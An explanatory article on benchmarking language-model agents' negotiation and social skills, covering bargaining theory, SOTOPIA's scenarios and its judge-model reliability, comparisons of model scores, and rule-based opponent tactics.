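# Testing the social intelligence of language-model agents in negotiation against adaptive opponents

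## The basic terms of a negotiation test

In a negotiation test, a language model bargains in ordinary language over the terms of a deal, and the experimenter scores the result. The agent is the model under test, together with its instructions and any planning or memory software around it. The opponent is the other side, which may be a program, another language model or a person. Each side has goals and limits that the other cannot see. An episode is one complete negotiation, from the opening message to a deal, a walk-away or the turn limit. In the more demanding tests, the opponent is adaptive, meaning that its moves depend on what the agent has done, including any bluffs or careless disclosures.

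### From exam questions to conversations

In older tests of social reasoning, a language model reads a short story and answers a multiple-choice question about it, and is scored on accuracy. Many of these tests descend from the Sally-Anne task in developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has understood that Sally holds a false belief. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others theory of mind. *SocialVeil* (2026) lists several well-known tests, including ToMi (theory of mind in short texts), FauxPas (social blunders) and SocialIQA (motives and reactions in everyday events). Researchers are still building such tests. *CogToM* (2026) has 46 types of task and more than 8,000 items.

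In all of these, the story is fixed, and the model's answers don't change what Sally does. In bargaining, the right answer depends on the other side's offers, so an examiner can't write it down beforehand. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023), a role-play environment for language agents, gives the example of a seller who wants at least $3,400 for a used BMW. The seller may do well to ask for more if the buyer opens high, and can argue that the car is worth more or threaten to leave if the buyer opens with a low offer.

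A model that does well on the exam may still bargain badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this with a very simple opponent, a rock-paper-scissors player that repeats one move for 100 rounds. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its own play was hardly better than chance. With a win worth 1 point and a loss −1, it fell short of the best reply by 0.97 points a round, compared with 1 point for random play. Mixtral, the best language model in that experiment, fell short by 0.54 points, and a simple learning program that keeps a table of past results fell short by 0.08. Riemer and colleagues call predicting the opponent literal theory of mind and adapting one's own play functional theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between them the "knowing-doing gap".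 These models are several generations old, so their scores are no guide to how current ones would do. But the exam has the same flaw whichever model takes it, because a question about the opponent tests only prediction.

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied four techniques that raise scores on story tests to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the resulting versions in conversations. On goal-directed work such as maths questions, coding and document editing, no technique gave a statistically significant gain, and one lowered the Llama model's physics score by 6.55 points. The GPT-4o versions did improve in counselling and emotional-support conversations. None of the tasks was a negotiation, so this is evidence about the story-test format and only indirectly about bargaining.

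There were also practical reasons to move from fixed tests to interactive ones. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, point out that outsiders can rarely check whether a fixed test has leaked into a model's training data, and that fixed tests become too easy as models improve. A negotiation gets harder as the opponents get better. However, according to *SI-Bench* (2025), interactive tests still rely on templated scenarios and simulated partners, which don't closely resemble how people actually talk.

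### One episode, start to finish

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) builds its test from cases that business schools use to teach negotiation. In one, a company recruiter and the finalist for a senior marketing job must agree on seven issues, including salary, signing bonus, start date and office.

Each side first receives the shared setting and a private role description. The role description sets how many points each possible term is worth to that side, and what the side gets if the talks fail. The recruiter wants an early start and a particular office, and loses points as salary and bonus rise. The candidate wants a late start and more money. The two may want the same thing on remote work, but neither knows this at the start. Some combinations of terms are impossible. For example, the candidate can have a special rotation only with one of the three start dates.

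The two then exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. The experimenters balance who speaks first, since that may be an advantage. At the end each party writes out the agreed terms in a fixed, machine-readable form. A program checks that both versions are valid and that they match, and then converts the terms into points for each side. If the versions conflict, the episode counts as no deal and both sides fall back on their outside options. Nobody has to judge whether the agent sounded persuasive. (SOTOPIA works differently and has a language model score the transcript.)

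The matching step is needed because two models can both announce a deal without having accepted the same terms. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem in their design, where before every public message the agent writes a private note stating which offers it would accept. These notes let the researchers detect when an agent offers terms worse than its stated limit, which the public messages alone would not reveal.

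### Dividing a fixed gain

Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating only the price of a car, and the seller has a second buyer who will pay 3,000. Selling to that second buyer is the seller's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is what a party gets if there is no deal. Roger Fisher and William Ury set out the idea in 1981, and it has been standard in negotiation teaching since.

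The reservation price follows from the BATNA. It is the worst price a party can accept without being worse off than with no deal. *What is the Reservation Point in Negotiation?*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes it as the point of indifference between the two. For this seller it is 3,000. Suppose the buyer can get an equally good car elsewhere for 4,000. The buyer's reservation price is then 4,000, and the prices between 3,000 and 4,000 form the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), the range of deals that both parties prefer to no deal.

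They settle at 3,700. The seller is 700 better off than without a deal and the buyer 300 better off, so the joint value of the deal is 1,000. The surplus share is the part of this total that one party captures. For the seller it is

(3,700 − 3,000) / (4,000 − 3,000) = 70%.

An evaluator could not learn much from the price alone. If the buyer's limit had been 3,750, the same price of 3,700 would have given the seller 93% of the gain. This is one reason researchers like to set the limits themselves. With real sales, they would have to guess them.

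Any price inside the zone yields the same joint value of 1,000. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. If the buyer's limit were 2,800, there would be no zone, and both should walk away. Zhu and colleagues screen models with a case like this and drop those that can't reliably walk away.

Failed talks also complicate the scoring. In the car sale, an agent that holds out for 90% and closes one deal in three earns an average of 300, while an agent that always settles for half earns 500. If only completed deals are counted, the first agent appears better, averaging 900 to the second's 500. Davidson and colleagues therefore report payoffs over all episodes and over only those that ended in agreement.

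### Making the gain larger

When a negotiation covers more than one issue, the parties can change the total gain as well as how they divide it. Suppose a candidate and a recruiter have to agree on a salary and a start date. Getting their preferred salary is worth 60 points to the candidate and 40 to the recruiter. Getting their preferred start date is worth 40 points to the candidate and 60 to the recruiter. If they don't reach a deal, both get zero.

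If the two sides meet halfway on each issue, the candidate gets 30 + 20 = 50 points and the recruiter gets 20 + 30 = 50. If the candidate instead gets everything it wants on salary and the recruiter gets everything it wants on the start date, each gets 60. The joint value rises from 100 to 120 because each side gives up what it cares about less.

| Deal | Candidate | Recruiter | Joint value | Product |
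|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Salary to candidate, start date to recruiter | 60 | 60 | 120 | 3,600 |
| The reverse trade | 40 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Salary and a quarter of the start date to candidate | 70 | 45 | 115 | 3,150 |
| Everything to candidate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Negotiation teachers call dividing the available value "value claiming" and enlarging it "value creation". Davidson and colleagues call an issue "distributive" when one side's gain is the other's loss, and a game "integrative" when the sides weight the issues differently, so that both can gain by trading concessions. They also describe "compatible" issues, where both sides want the same thing and only need to find that out, as when two people sharing a pizza both like a lot of cheese.

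A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Splitting both issues halfway is not Pareto-efficient, because the 60–60 trade is better for both parties. The 60–60 trade is Pareto-efficient, but a Pareto-efficient deal can still be unfair. Giving the candidate everything also qualifies, because any change that helps the recruiter then hurts the candidate.

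Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one deal from the efficient ones. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal:

(candidate's points − candidate's BATNA) × (recruiter's points − recruiter's BATNA).

In the job offer, the Nash bargaining solution is the 60–60 trade, with a product of 3,600. In the car sale, it is a price of 3,500, which splits the gain equally. A better outside option changes the solution. If the candidate already has another offer worth 30 points, and the parties can divide the start date finely, the product peaks where the candidate gets 65 points and the recruiter 52.5. The candidate's share of the surplus is then only 40%, because the candidate could get 30 of the 65 points without a deal.

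Nash's rule uses a product rather than a total because only the product satisfies four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) reviews in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The deal must be Pareto-efficient, and parties in symmetric positions must receive equal payoffs. The result must also stay the same when options the parties would not have chosen anyway are removed, and when one party's points are rescaled. Joint value, the total of both sides' points, fails the last condition. Doubling every number in the recruiter's table changes nobody's preferences, but the highest total then comes from giving the recruiter everything. The product still selects the same trade. A score for joint value therefore makes sense only where both sides' points share a unit, such as money, or where the test's designer has deliberately put them on one scale.

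Nash assumed two highly rational bargainers, equal in skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. A negotiation test deliberately breaks these assumptions by hiding the preferences and trying to measure skill. Kıbrıs notes that one can read a bargaining rule either as a description of what negotiators will do or as an arbitrator's advice. In a negotiation test, the rule is best used as a reference point. If an agent playing the candidate scores 70 and the other side scores 45, the agent has done better for itself than the Nash solution, but the joint score is 5 points lower than at 60–60. Whether this is better negotiating than 60–60 depends on what the designer wants to reward.

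### Self-play and cross-play

The score also depends on the opponent. In self-play, which Zhu and colleagues call "mirror-play", a model negotiates with a copy of itself. In cross-play, it negotiates with a different model. If the copies take both roles equally often, the average surplus share in self-play is 50% regardless of the model's skill, so self-play can only be used to measure other things, mainly how often the copies reach a deal and how much joint value they find.

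Self-play can mislead even there. Davidson and colleagues point out that a cooperative model may do well with a copy of itself but lose out to models that exploit it, while a model that does badly against itself may still beat weaker ones. In PieArena's results from February 2026, which predate newer models, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 without added planning software achieved 80% of the possible joint value in a six-issue job negotiation. Pairs of MBA students achieved 87%, a significant difference. In cross-play on a similar job case, the same model had the highest estimated skill at capturing surplus among 13 models, though its lead over the next few was within the margin of error. The results are compatible because the first measures how well the model creates value and the second how well it claims value.

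In machine learning, "self-play" also refers to a training method in which copies of a model play each other to produce training data, as in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024).

### Social and strategic intelligence

Papers in this field often present their scores as measures of "social intelligence" or "strategic intelligence", but neither term has an agreed definition. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) call social intelligence "still a poorly defined construct". *NICE* (2026) defines it as the capacity to understand, integrate into and adapt to social environments, an idea with roots in 1920s psychology, and divides it into 34 facets. Zhou and colleagues consider achieving and balancing several social goals at once a crucial part of it. Shoresh and colleagues define it by performance, as the ability to achieve objectives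 while communicating with others, over time, in settings that mix cooperation and competition. A tactful agent that accepts poor deals could do well under the *NICE* definition but badly under the performance definition.

Shoresh and colleagues also had eight models play 928 games of five kinds and tested how well a single overall rating for each model predicted performance. The ratings predicted which of two models would do better with an accuracy of 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the lowest-rated model outperformed the highest-rated about a quarter of the time. Measures of how the models behaved during play were more accurate, at 0.82. Among these, influence on others, transparency and adaptability were more predictive than skill at foreseeing the others' moves. This fits the rock-paper-scissors result, but a language model rated influence after reading the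 players' later decisions, which may make influence look more predictive than it is.

"Strategic intelligence" usually means something narrower. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses it for reasoning about goals in competitive settings, and tests it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measures it by chips won in newly generated card games with betting. Its ranking of models also predicted results in six other games, including a negotiation, so the skill may be broader than the betting games. But the betting games are zero-sum, so a model can rank first in them without ever having to look for a deal like the 60–60 trade.

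## SOTOPIA: role-play with private goals, scored by a language model

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built SOTOPIA as a general test of social skill, so it covers much more than betting games or business-school cases. In some situations, characters haggle over a price. In others, a character looks for a mutual friend at a party, shares a blanket, or asks a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. No simple program could score all of these, so a language model reads and scores each transcript. Using a language model as the judge lets one test cover such varied situations, but it is also the main reason to doubt the results.

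### Setting up an episode

The test has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 draft both, then corrected the drafts by hand and threw out about a tenth of the scenarios. GPT-4 based 60 scenarios on short texts from existing datasets about everyday norms, social reactions and dividing up items. The researchers made the other 30 by filling templates with data on price negotiations and on finding mutual friends.

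Each character has a name, age, occupation, personality traits, values, a decision-making style, a piece of public information and a secret. The researchers drew five suitable pairs of characters for each scenario, which gives 450 tasks.

The relationship between the characters decides what each side sees of the other. There are five types:

- Family members, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret.
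- Acquaintances see only the name, occupation, pronouns and public information.
- Strangers see nothing.

This can change the best move. A romantic partner who values conformity may stop texting if told that it's rude, while a caring one may respond better to hearing that it hurts.

Both sides know the scene, such as someone selling an antique chair on a patio for $100. Each side's goal is always hidden from the other. In this example, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90.

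The two agents then take turns, each time choosing one of five kinds of action: speaking, a non-verbal signal such as a smile or a hug, a physical action such as playing music, doing nothing, or leaving. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, which Zhou and colleagues found was normally enough for people to finish. Before each turn, the model receives the scenario, its character and goal, and the conversation so far. It doesn't receive the other side's goal, whereas in some simulations one model writes both parts and is given both sides' private information. Nothing carries over from one episode to the next, though a later extension, Lifelong-SOTOPIA, follows characters through many episodes.

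### Haggling over a phone

In one scenario, a seller has listed a new Samsung Galaxy S8 for $650. Both sides read the advert, in which the seller explains that a company turned out not to need six of these phones and offers to take a loss on them. The seller's private target is $610 and the buyer's is $454. Each side is told it will receive a bonus for beating its target and a penalty if the price is significantly worse than the target.

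In an episode with a person as the buyer, the seller starts by repeating the $650 price. The buyer objects that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. The seller lowers the price to $620 and mentions that this is slightly above the seller's target, which reveals the private number almost exactly. The buyer then offers $400, arguing that a buyer can't know where the phone came from or whether someone has modified it.

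When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at exactly its target price of $454, so every concession took the price above its target. People opened at $400 and often closed below $454.

This episode is hard to score with the terms from the car sale. No price satisfies both targets, because the buyer wants to pay at most $454 and the seller wants at least $610. The targets aren't reservation prices, since the instructions don't specify what either side gets if the talks fail. If they settle halfway, at $532, each is $78 short of its target. The scenario doesn't specify whether $78 counts as "significantly" worse, or whether the buyer should have walked away instead. A program can't compute a surplus share, so the judge model has to rate how well each side did.

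### Seven scores and their average

The judge model gives each side a whole-number score on seven dimensions, with a written reason for each.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
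| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or the character's reputation, got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now or in the longer term |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secrets and hidden intentions |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke social norms or laws |

On the last two, 0 is the best possible score, because Zhou and colleagues consider keeping secrets and following rules the minimum. The overall score is the plain average of the seven, so it can run from −30/7 (about −4.3) to 40/7 (about 5.7). For GPT-4 in 2023 it was

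(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 − 0.14 − 0.07) / 7 = 3.31.

Goal completion and financial benefits come closest to a negotiator's payoff, but both are less exact than points from a payoff table. Under the guidelines, human raters should give some credit for effort towards a goal the character didn't reach, so a buyer who argues well but overpays can still earn a few points. In the same guidelines, a free pizza is worth 1 point out of 5 on the financial scale.

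### Checking the judge model against people

Zhou and colleagues collected human ratings of 222 episodes to test whether GPT-4 could do the scoring. Two models played 180 of the episodes, and the other 42 involved at least one person. The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 43 of 235 workers passed the entry test, which compared their ratings with the researchers'. Two raters scored each episode. They followed the same instructions as GPT-4 and did not know which characters were models.

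The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Dimension | When models play | When people play |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
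| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not reported |

A correlation of 0.71 means that GPT-4's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50). This is good enough to compare models over hundreds of episodes, where random errors largely cancel out, but too weak to determine who did better in a single negotiation. After the researchers grouped the scores into five bands, agreement among the human raters on goal completion was only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement lowers the correlation, so GPT-4's goal scores may be somewhat more accurate than 0.71 suggests.

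For negotiation, the most worrying correlation is the one for finances, which falls from 0.62 when models play to 0.34 when people do. At 0.34, the judge's score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in what human raters thought a person had gained. This estimate is rough because few of the episodes involved people. Even so, comparisons of people and models on financial gain should use human raters, or a scenario in which a program can compute the gain.

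Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is consistently generous. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it tended to score higher, especially on secrets and social rules. It also rated weak models higher than people did. GPT-4 gave Llama 2 70B an average of 8.10 for believability, while human raters gave it 4.28. For GPT-4's own play, the two averages were 9.28 and 7.63. The human averages cover fewer episodes, so the comparison isn't exact. On goals and believability, GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the models in the same order, but GPT-4's scores differed less between models.

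These correlations apply to one judge and one group of models. The 2023 models differed widely in skill, and judging errors of the same size would produce a lower correlation among closely matched models. When Zhou and colleagues tried Llama 2 as the judge, its correlation with human ratings of goal completion was only 0.24.

Later papers have used other judges, including GPT-4o in *Sotopia-RL* (2025) and GPT-5-Chat in *One Model, All Roles* (2026). The 2023 figures don't validate either judge. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did check its own judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, against three human annotators on 100 dialogues. The correlations were 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships, much higher than GPT-4's in 2023. Part of the improvement may come from the question. The goal prompt printed in the paper asks for a yes or no backed by a quotation, which people agree on more easily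 than a mark out of ten.

### The 2023 results

Zhou and colleagues had four models play each other in every pairing. All four are now several generations old. Average goal completion was 7.62 for GPT-4, 6.45 for GPT-3.5, 5.38 for Llama 2 70B and 4.10 for MPT-30B, a small open model. Their financial scores followed the same order but were much closer together, ranging from 0.81 down to 0.28.

Llama 2 matched or beat GPT-3.5 on several fixed tests at the time, but it did clearly worse in conversation. In its transcripts, it dropped out of character, failed to move the conversation forward and did not respond to the other side.

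A weak opponent usually lowered the other side's score as well. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find a friend they had in common. Llama 2 kept leaving GPT-4's questions unanswered, GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed the task. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak opponents lower scores because most SOTOPIA scenarios are fundamentally cooperative. In a pure price negotiation, a weak opponent should help the agent, because it gives away more of the surplus. SOTOPIA averages the two kinds of scenario, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are tested and partly on how many scenarios need cooperation.

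GPT-4 was no better than the other models at keeping secrets. In one scenario, its character had to persuade a fellow prisoner to confess without revealing that the character had covered up a brother's crime. The model opened by admitting the cover-up. MPT had the best score for secrecy, possibly because it said less of substance.

### People and GPT-4 on the hard tasks

To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers picked the 20 tasks that looked hardest for it. These were the tasks with the largest gap between the best score any model could plausibly reach and the worst score GPT-4 could plausibly get. They estimated these scores as three standard deviations above and below the average. People then played 40 episodes against GPT-4 and 20 against each other, without knowing whether the other player was a person or GPT-4.

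With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 on goal completion against people. People averaged 5.95 against GPT-4 and 6.15 against each other, and both scores were higher than GPT-4's by a statistically significant margin. Human raters gave GPT-4 5.25, compared with 6.53 for people playing GPT-4 and 6.05 for people playing each other. Only the 6.53 was significantly higher than GPT-4's score.

The gap therefore seems real, but the researchers measured it on tasks they chose because GPT-4 was likely to do badly on them, so it is weak evidence about the other 430 tasks. There was also no significant difference in financial benefits, where GPT-4 scored 0.50 and people scored 0.70 and 0.45.

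Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to a few habits. They illustrate these with example episodes but count only message length. One habit is opening at the target price, as in the phone sale. Another is compromising too early. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted. GPT-4 also repeated the other side's point before answering it, and used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made it overly helpful. This would be a handicap in bargaining, because an agent that always compromises is easy to exploit.

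### Scores of newer models

By 2025, leading models had similar scores on the full set of scenarios. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, used GPT-4o as the judge and had each model play a copy of itself. Goal completion was 8.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8.19 for GPT-4o, 7.93 for OpenAI's o1 and 7.85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 7.91, slightly above Gemini. Against GPT-4o, however, Gemini scored 8.12 and Qwen only 6.71, so the two were close only in self-play. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained for such conversations scored 9.08 in self-play, higher than all of these models.

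Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In *SocialRL*, the same Qwen2.5-7B model, again playing itself on the 90 scenarios, scored 5.67 with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge, 2.24 points below the 2025 figure. GPT-4 and Llama 2 were the same distance apart in 2023. Other settings may have differed too, but changing the judge could plausibly shift a model's score by that much on its own.

The hard set has also changed, from 20 tasks originally to 14 scenarios in later papers. *Sotopia-RL* runs ten pairs of characters through each scenario, while *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports 70 hard tasks in total. The human scores of about 6 from 2023 are therefore not a baseline for newer results.

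*SocialRL*, from September 2026, reports some of the most recent results on the original scenarios. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.66 on goal completion across four opponents, and four small open models averaged 5.60 to 7.57 before training. On the hard set, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.99 and the small models averaged 4.55 to 6.72. (OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.) Average scores still separate a large model from a small one, but the gap depends heavily on the opponent. The next table shows goal completion on the hard set for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 4B, one of the small models.

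| Opponent | GPT-5.5 | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.49 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.77 | 5.51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 7.75 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.95 | 7.05 |

GPT-5.5 leads Gemma by more than 3 points against the two smallest opponents, but the two are level within the margin of error when the opponent is GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 does worse against itself, as expected when goals conflict, while Gemma does better, perhaps because GPT-5.5 is an accommodating opponent. In a dialogue from a related set of scenarios, a small Qwen model had to persuade GPT-5.5's character to play a board game faster, and GPT-5.5 proposed the time limit itself. The judge gave the small model no credit, but a more lenient judge might have given it some.

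Newer models are even closer together in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which adapted social situations from SOTOPIA into 180 scenarios with outcomes that a program can check. In one, neighbours have to split a $240 fence repair bill, and each has private limits on what they can pay. After the conversation, each side separately records what it thinks they agreed. The program checks that the two records match and respect both sides' private conditions. A judge model then checks that the conversation supports the agreement, for example that nobody claimed authority they didn't have. An episode that passes both checks is a "verified success".

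The researchers tested thirteen models on 60 of the scenarios, always against Qwen3-8B, and also collected SOTOPIA's seven scores. The table shows eight of the models, and the overall average is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Goal completion | Relationship | Average of seven | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 2.22 | 4.26 | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 2.17 | 4.30 | 80.8% |
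| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 1.99 | 4.26 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 2.84 | 4.41 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.62 | 3.10 | 4.40 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 2.38 | 4.25 | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 2.68 | 4.18 | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 2.15 | 3.28 | 20.4% |

All the models except Qwen3-8B scored between 9.12 and 9.75 on goal completion, but their verified success rates ranged from 50% to 82.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash on goals but had a much lower verified success rate. Across all thirteen models, 36% of the conversations that the judge rated 8 or higher on goals failed verification. The second judge model decided some of these failures, and human annotators agreed with it in only 82% of pilot cases. But Gemini still beat Luna by 87% to 74% on the program's check alone.

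These aren't the original 90 scenarios, and a stronger opponent might spread the scores out more. Even so, the leading models now get similar goal scores from a judge model, although they still differ a lot in whether their agreements work.

### Whether one average over seven dimensions means anything

The dimensions that vary most between models decide the ranking by average score, even though all seven scales are eleven points wide and appear to be weighted equally. In 2023, goal completion, believability and knowledge accounted for 82% of the difference between GPT-4's average and MPT's, financial benefits for 5%, and secrets and social rules for almost nothing. A model could therefore bargain noticeably better than another and gain very little on it in the overall average.

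Averaging the judge's seven scores can also hide an important difference. On the hard tasks of 2023, people paired with GPT-4 scored 1.1 points higher than it did on goal completion. Their lead in the average was only 0.09 points (2.68 to 2.59), partly because they lost 0.6 points for breaking social rules.

A deeper problem is that the seven scores have no common unit. There is no agreed rate for trading relationship points against financial points, and the right rate would depend on the situation. In the phone sale, the buyer can reasonably put the price ahead of the relationship, since the two strangers may never meet again. For siblings dividing an inheritance, the relationship may be worth more than any item. SOTOPIA uses the same weights in both cases. In a sale, it also counts the price twice, once as the goal and once as a financial benefit.

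*SocialGym* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of the average. Ten models played games with fixed rules, and a judge model scored every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. In the 18 competitive games, the models' average scores put them in almost the same order as their Elo ratings, which are based on game results (a rank correlation of 0.98). However, the transcripts given to the judge included the game outcomes. Even without the goal score, the average of the other six dimensions was higher for the player with the higher reward in 81% of comparisons. Winners may have done better on those dimensions, or the judge may have raised all their scores because the transcripts showed that they had won. Most SOTOPIA scenarios have no rule that determines a winner, so their transcripts don't give the judge this information.

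In Kang and colleagues' results, the average score puts the models in the wrong order for anyone who cares about workable agreements. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the most verified successes but ranks only eighth of thirteen by average score, while GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max rank first and second. The differences are small, and Qwen3.8-Max was also the judge. But the three models with the most verified successes had the lowest relationship scores of any model except Qwen3-8B, and this lowered their averages. For a negotiation, it is therefore better to report goal completion, money and relationship separately and let readers decide how much each matters.

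## Who plays the opponent, and how it adapts

SOTOPIA scores depend heavily on the other player, so test designers have to choose the opponent as carefully as the scenario. The options in this table go roughly from least to most adaptive.

| Opponent | What it can test | Cost | Can someone else repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a fixed concession schedule | Patience, and knowing when to accept or walk away | Almost none | Yes, exactly |
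| Program that reacts to the agent's last moves | Also whether the agent notices the reaction and uses it | Almost none | Yes, given the same random draws |
| Language model that reads the conversation | Also argument, bluffing and careless disclosure | Computing time or fees for every message | Roughly, while the same model is available |
| Opponent that learns across episodes | Whether a tactic keeps working | Long series of episodes | Only with the same memory and order of episodes |
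| Person | How the agent does with people | Recruitment, pay and time | Only on average, with similar people |

### Opponents that follow a schedule

Programs that bargain are much older than language models. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, set out rules for software that would negotiate the terms of services inside British Telecom, such as the price and deadline for vetting a customer. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) cite these rules as the inspiration for the bargaining protocol in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*

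In the simplest rules, the offer depends only on the time. A seller whose acceptable prices run from min (its reservation price) to max asks, at time t,

price(t) = min + (1 − α(t)) × (max − min),

and a buyer offers min + α(t) × (max − min). Here α(t) is the fraction of the range that the program has conceded so far. It starts at a constant κ, which fixes the opening offer, and reaches 1 at the deadline T, when the program offers its reservation price. There are two versions:

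- polynomial: α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)
- exponential: α(t) = κ^((1 − t/T)^β)

The number β sets the shape of the curve. When β is below 1, the program concedes little until the deadline is close, a tactic called "Boulware". When β is above 1, it gives away most of the range early, a tactic called "Conceder". At β = 1, the polynomial version concedes the same amount every round. The program accepts any offer at least as good for it as the one it was about to make.

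In the earlier car sale example, the seller's limit is 3,000 and the buyer's is 4,000. The seller starts at 5,000 (κ = 0) and has ten rounds. A stubborn seller uses β = 0.25, so α is the fourth power of t/10. A yielding seller uses β = 4, so α is the fourth root of t/10. The buyer starts at 2,000 and adds 200 each round. The seller speaks first in every round.

| Round | Stubborn seller asks | Yielding seller asks | Buyer bids |
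|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 3,875 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 4,997 | 3,663 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 4,984 | 3,520 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 4,949 | 3,409 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 4,875 | 3,318 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 4,741 | 3,240 | 3,200 |
| 7 | 4,520 | 3,171 | 3,400 |
| 8 | 4,181 | 3,109 | 3,600 |
| 9 | 3,688 | 3,052 | 3,800 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The yielding seller accepts the buyer's bid of 3,200 in round 6 because its own next price would have been lower, at 3,171. The buyer captures 80% of the surplus. With the stubborn seller, the same buyer follows the same plan but accepts 3,688 in round 9 and captures only 31%.

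Stubbornness worked here, but there would have been no deal if the buyer had left after round 8. Faratin and colleagues found this trade-off when they ran nine kinds of tactic against each other in 200 randomly generated price negotiations. Stubborn tactics got good prices when they reached a deal, but they reached significantly fewer deals, and tactics that conceded at a steady rate did better with both long and short deadlines. The researchers had expected stubborn tactics to do best when there was plenty of time. They attributed the failed prediction to the mix of tactics in the population, so stubborn tactics might have won against other opponents.

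A schedule can test whether an agent can wait, and whether it walks away when no acceptable deal exists. It can't test persuasion, because no argument changes the price. It is also easy to beat, since a buyer that bids 3,000 in every round gets that price from either seller in round 10 and captures the whole surplus.

### Opponents that react to the last move

Faratin and colleagues also wrote tactics that imitate the other side. In relative tit-for-tat, the program matches the other side's last concession in percentage terms:

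next offer = own last offer × (other side's previous offer / other side's latest offer).

In relative tit-for-tat, if the buyer raises its bid from 2,000 to 2,200, a seller asking 5,000 drops to 5,000 × 2,000/2,200 = 4,545. In absolute tit-for-tat, the seller matches the increase of 200 and asks 4,800, give or take a small random amount. A third version responds to the change over several past offers. The program adjusts the result if it falls outside the program's acceptable range. Designers can also blend tactics. If a schedule suggests 4,900 and has three times the weight of relative tit-for-tat, the seller asks 0.75 × 4,900 + 0.25 × 4,545 = 4,811.

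An agent can learn something about such an opponent by making a small concession and watching the response. But once the agent has worked out these rules, they are as easy to beat as a schedule. If a buyer opens at 100 and then bids 200, it has doubled its offer, so the formula halves the seller's price to 2,500, which the program then raises to its limit of 3,000. The 1998 experiments showed a milder form of this problem, with buyers doing better than sellers partly because a given percentage of the seller's higher price is a larger sum.

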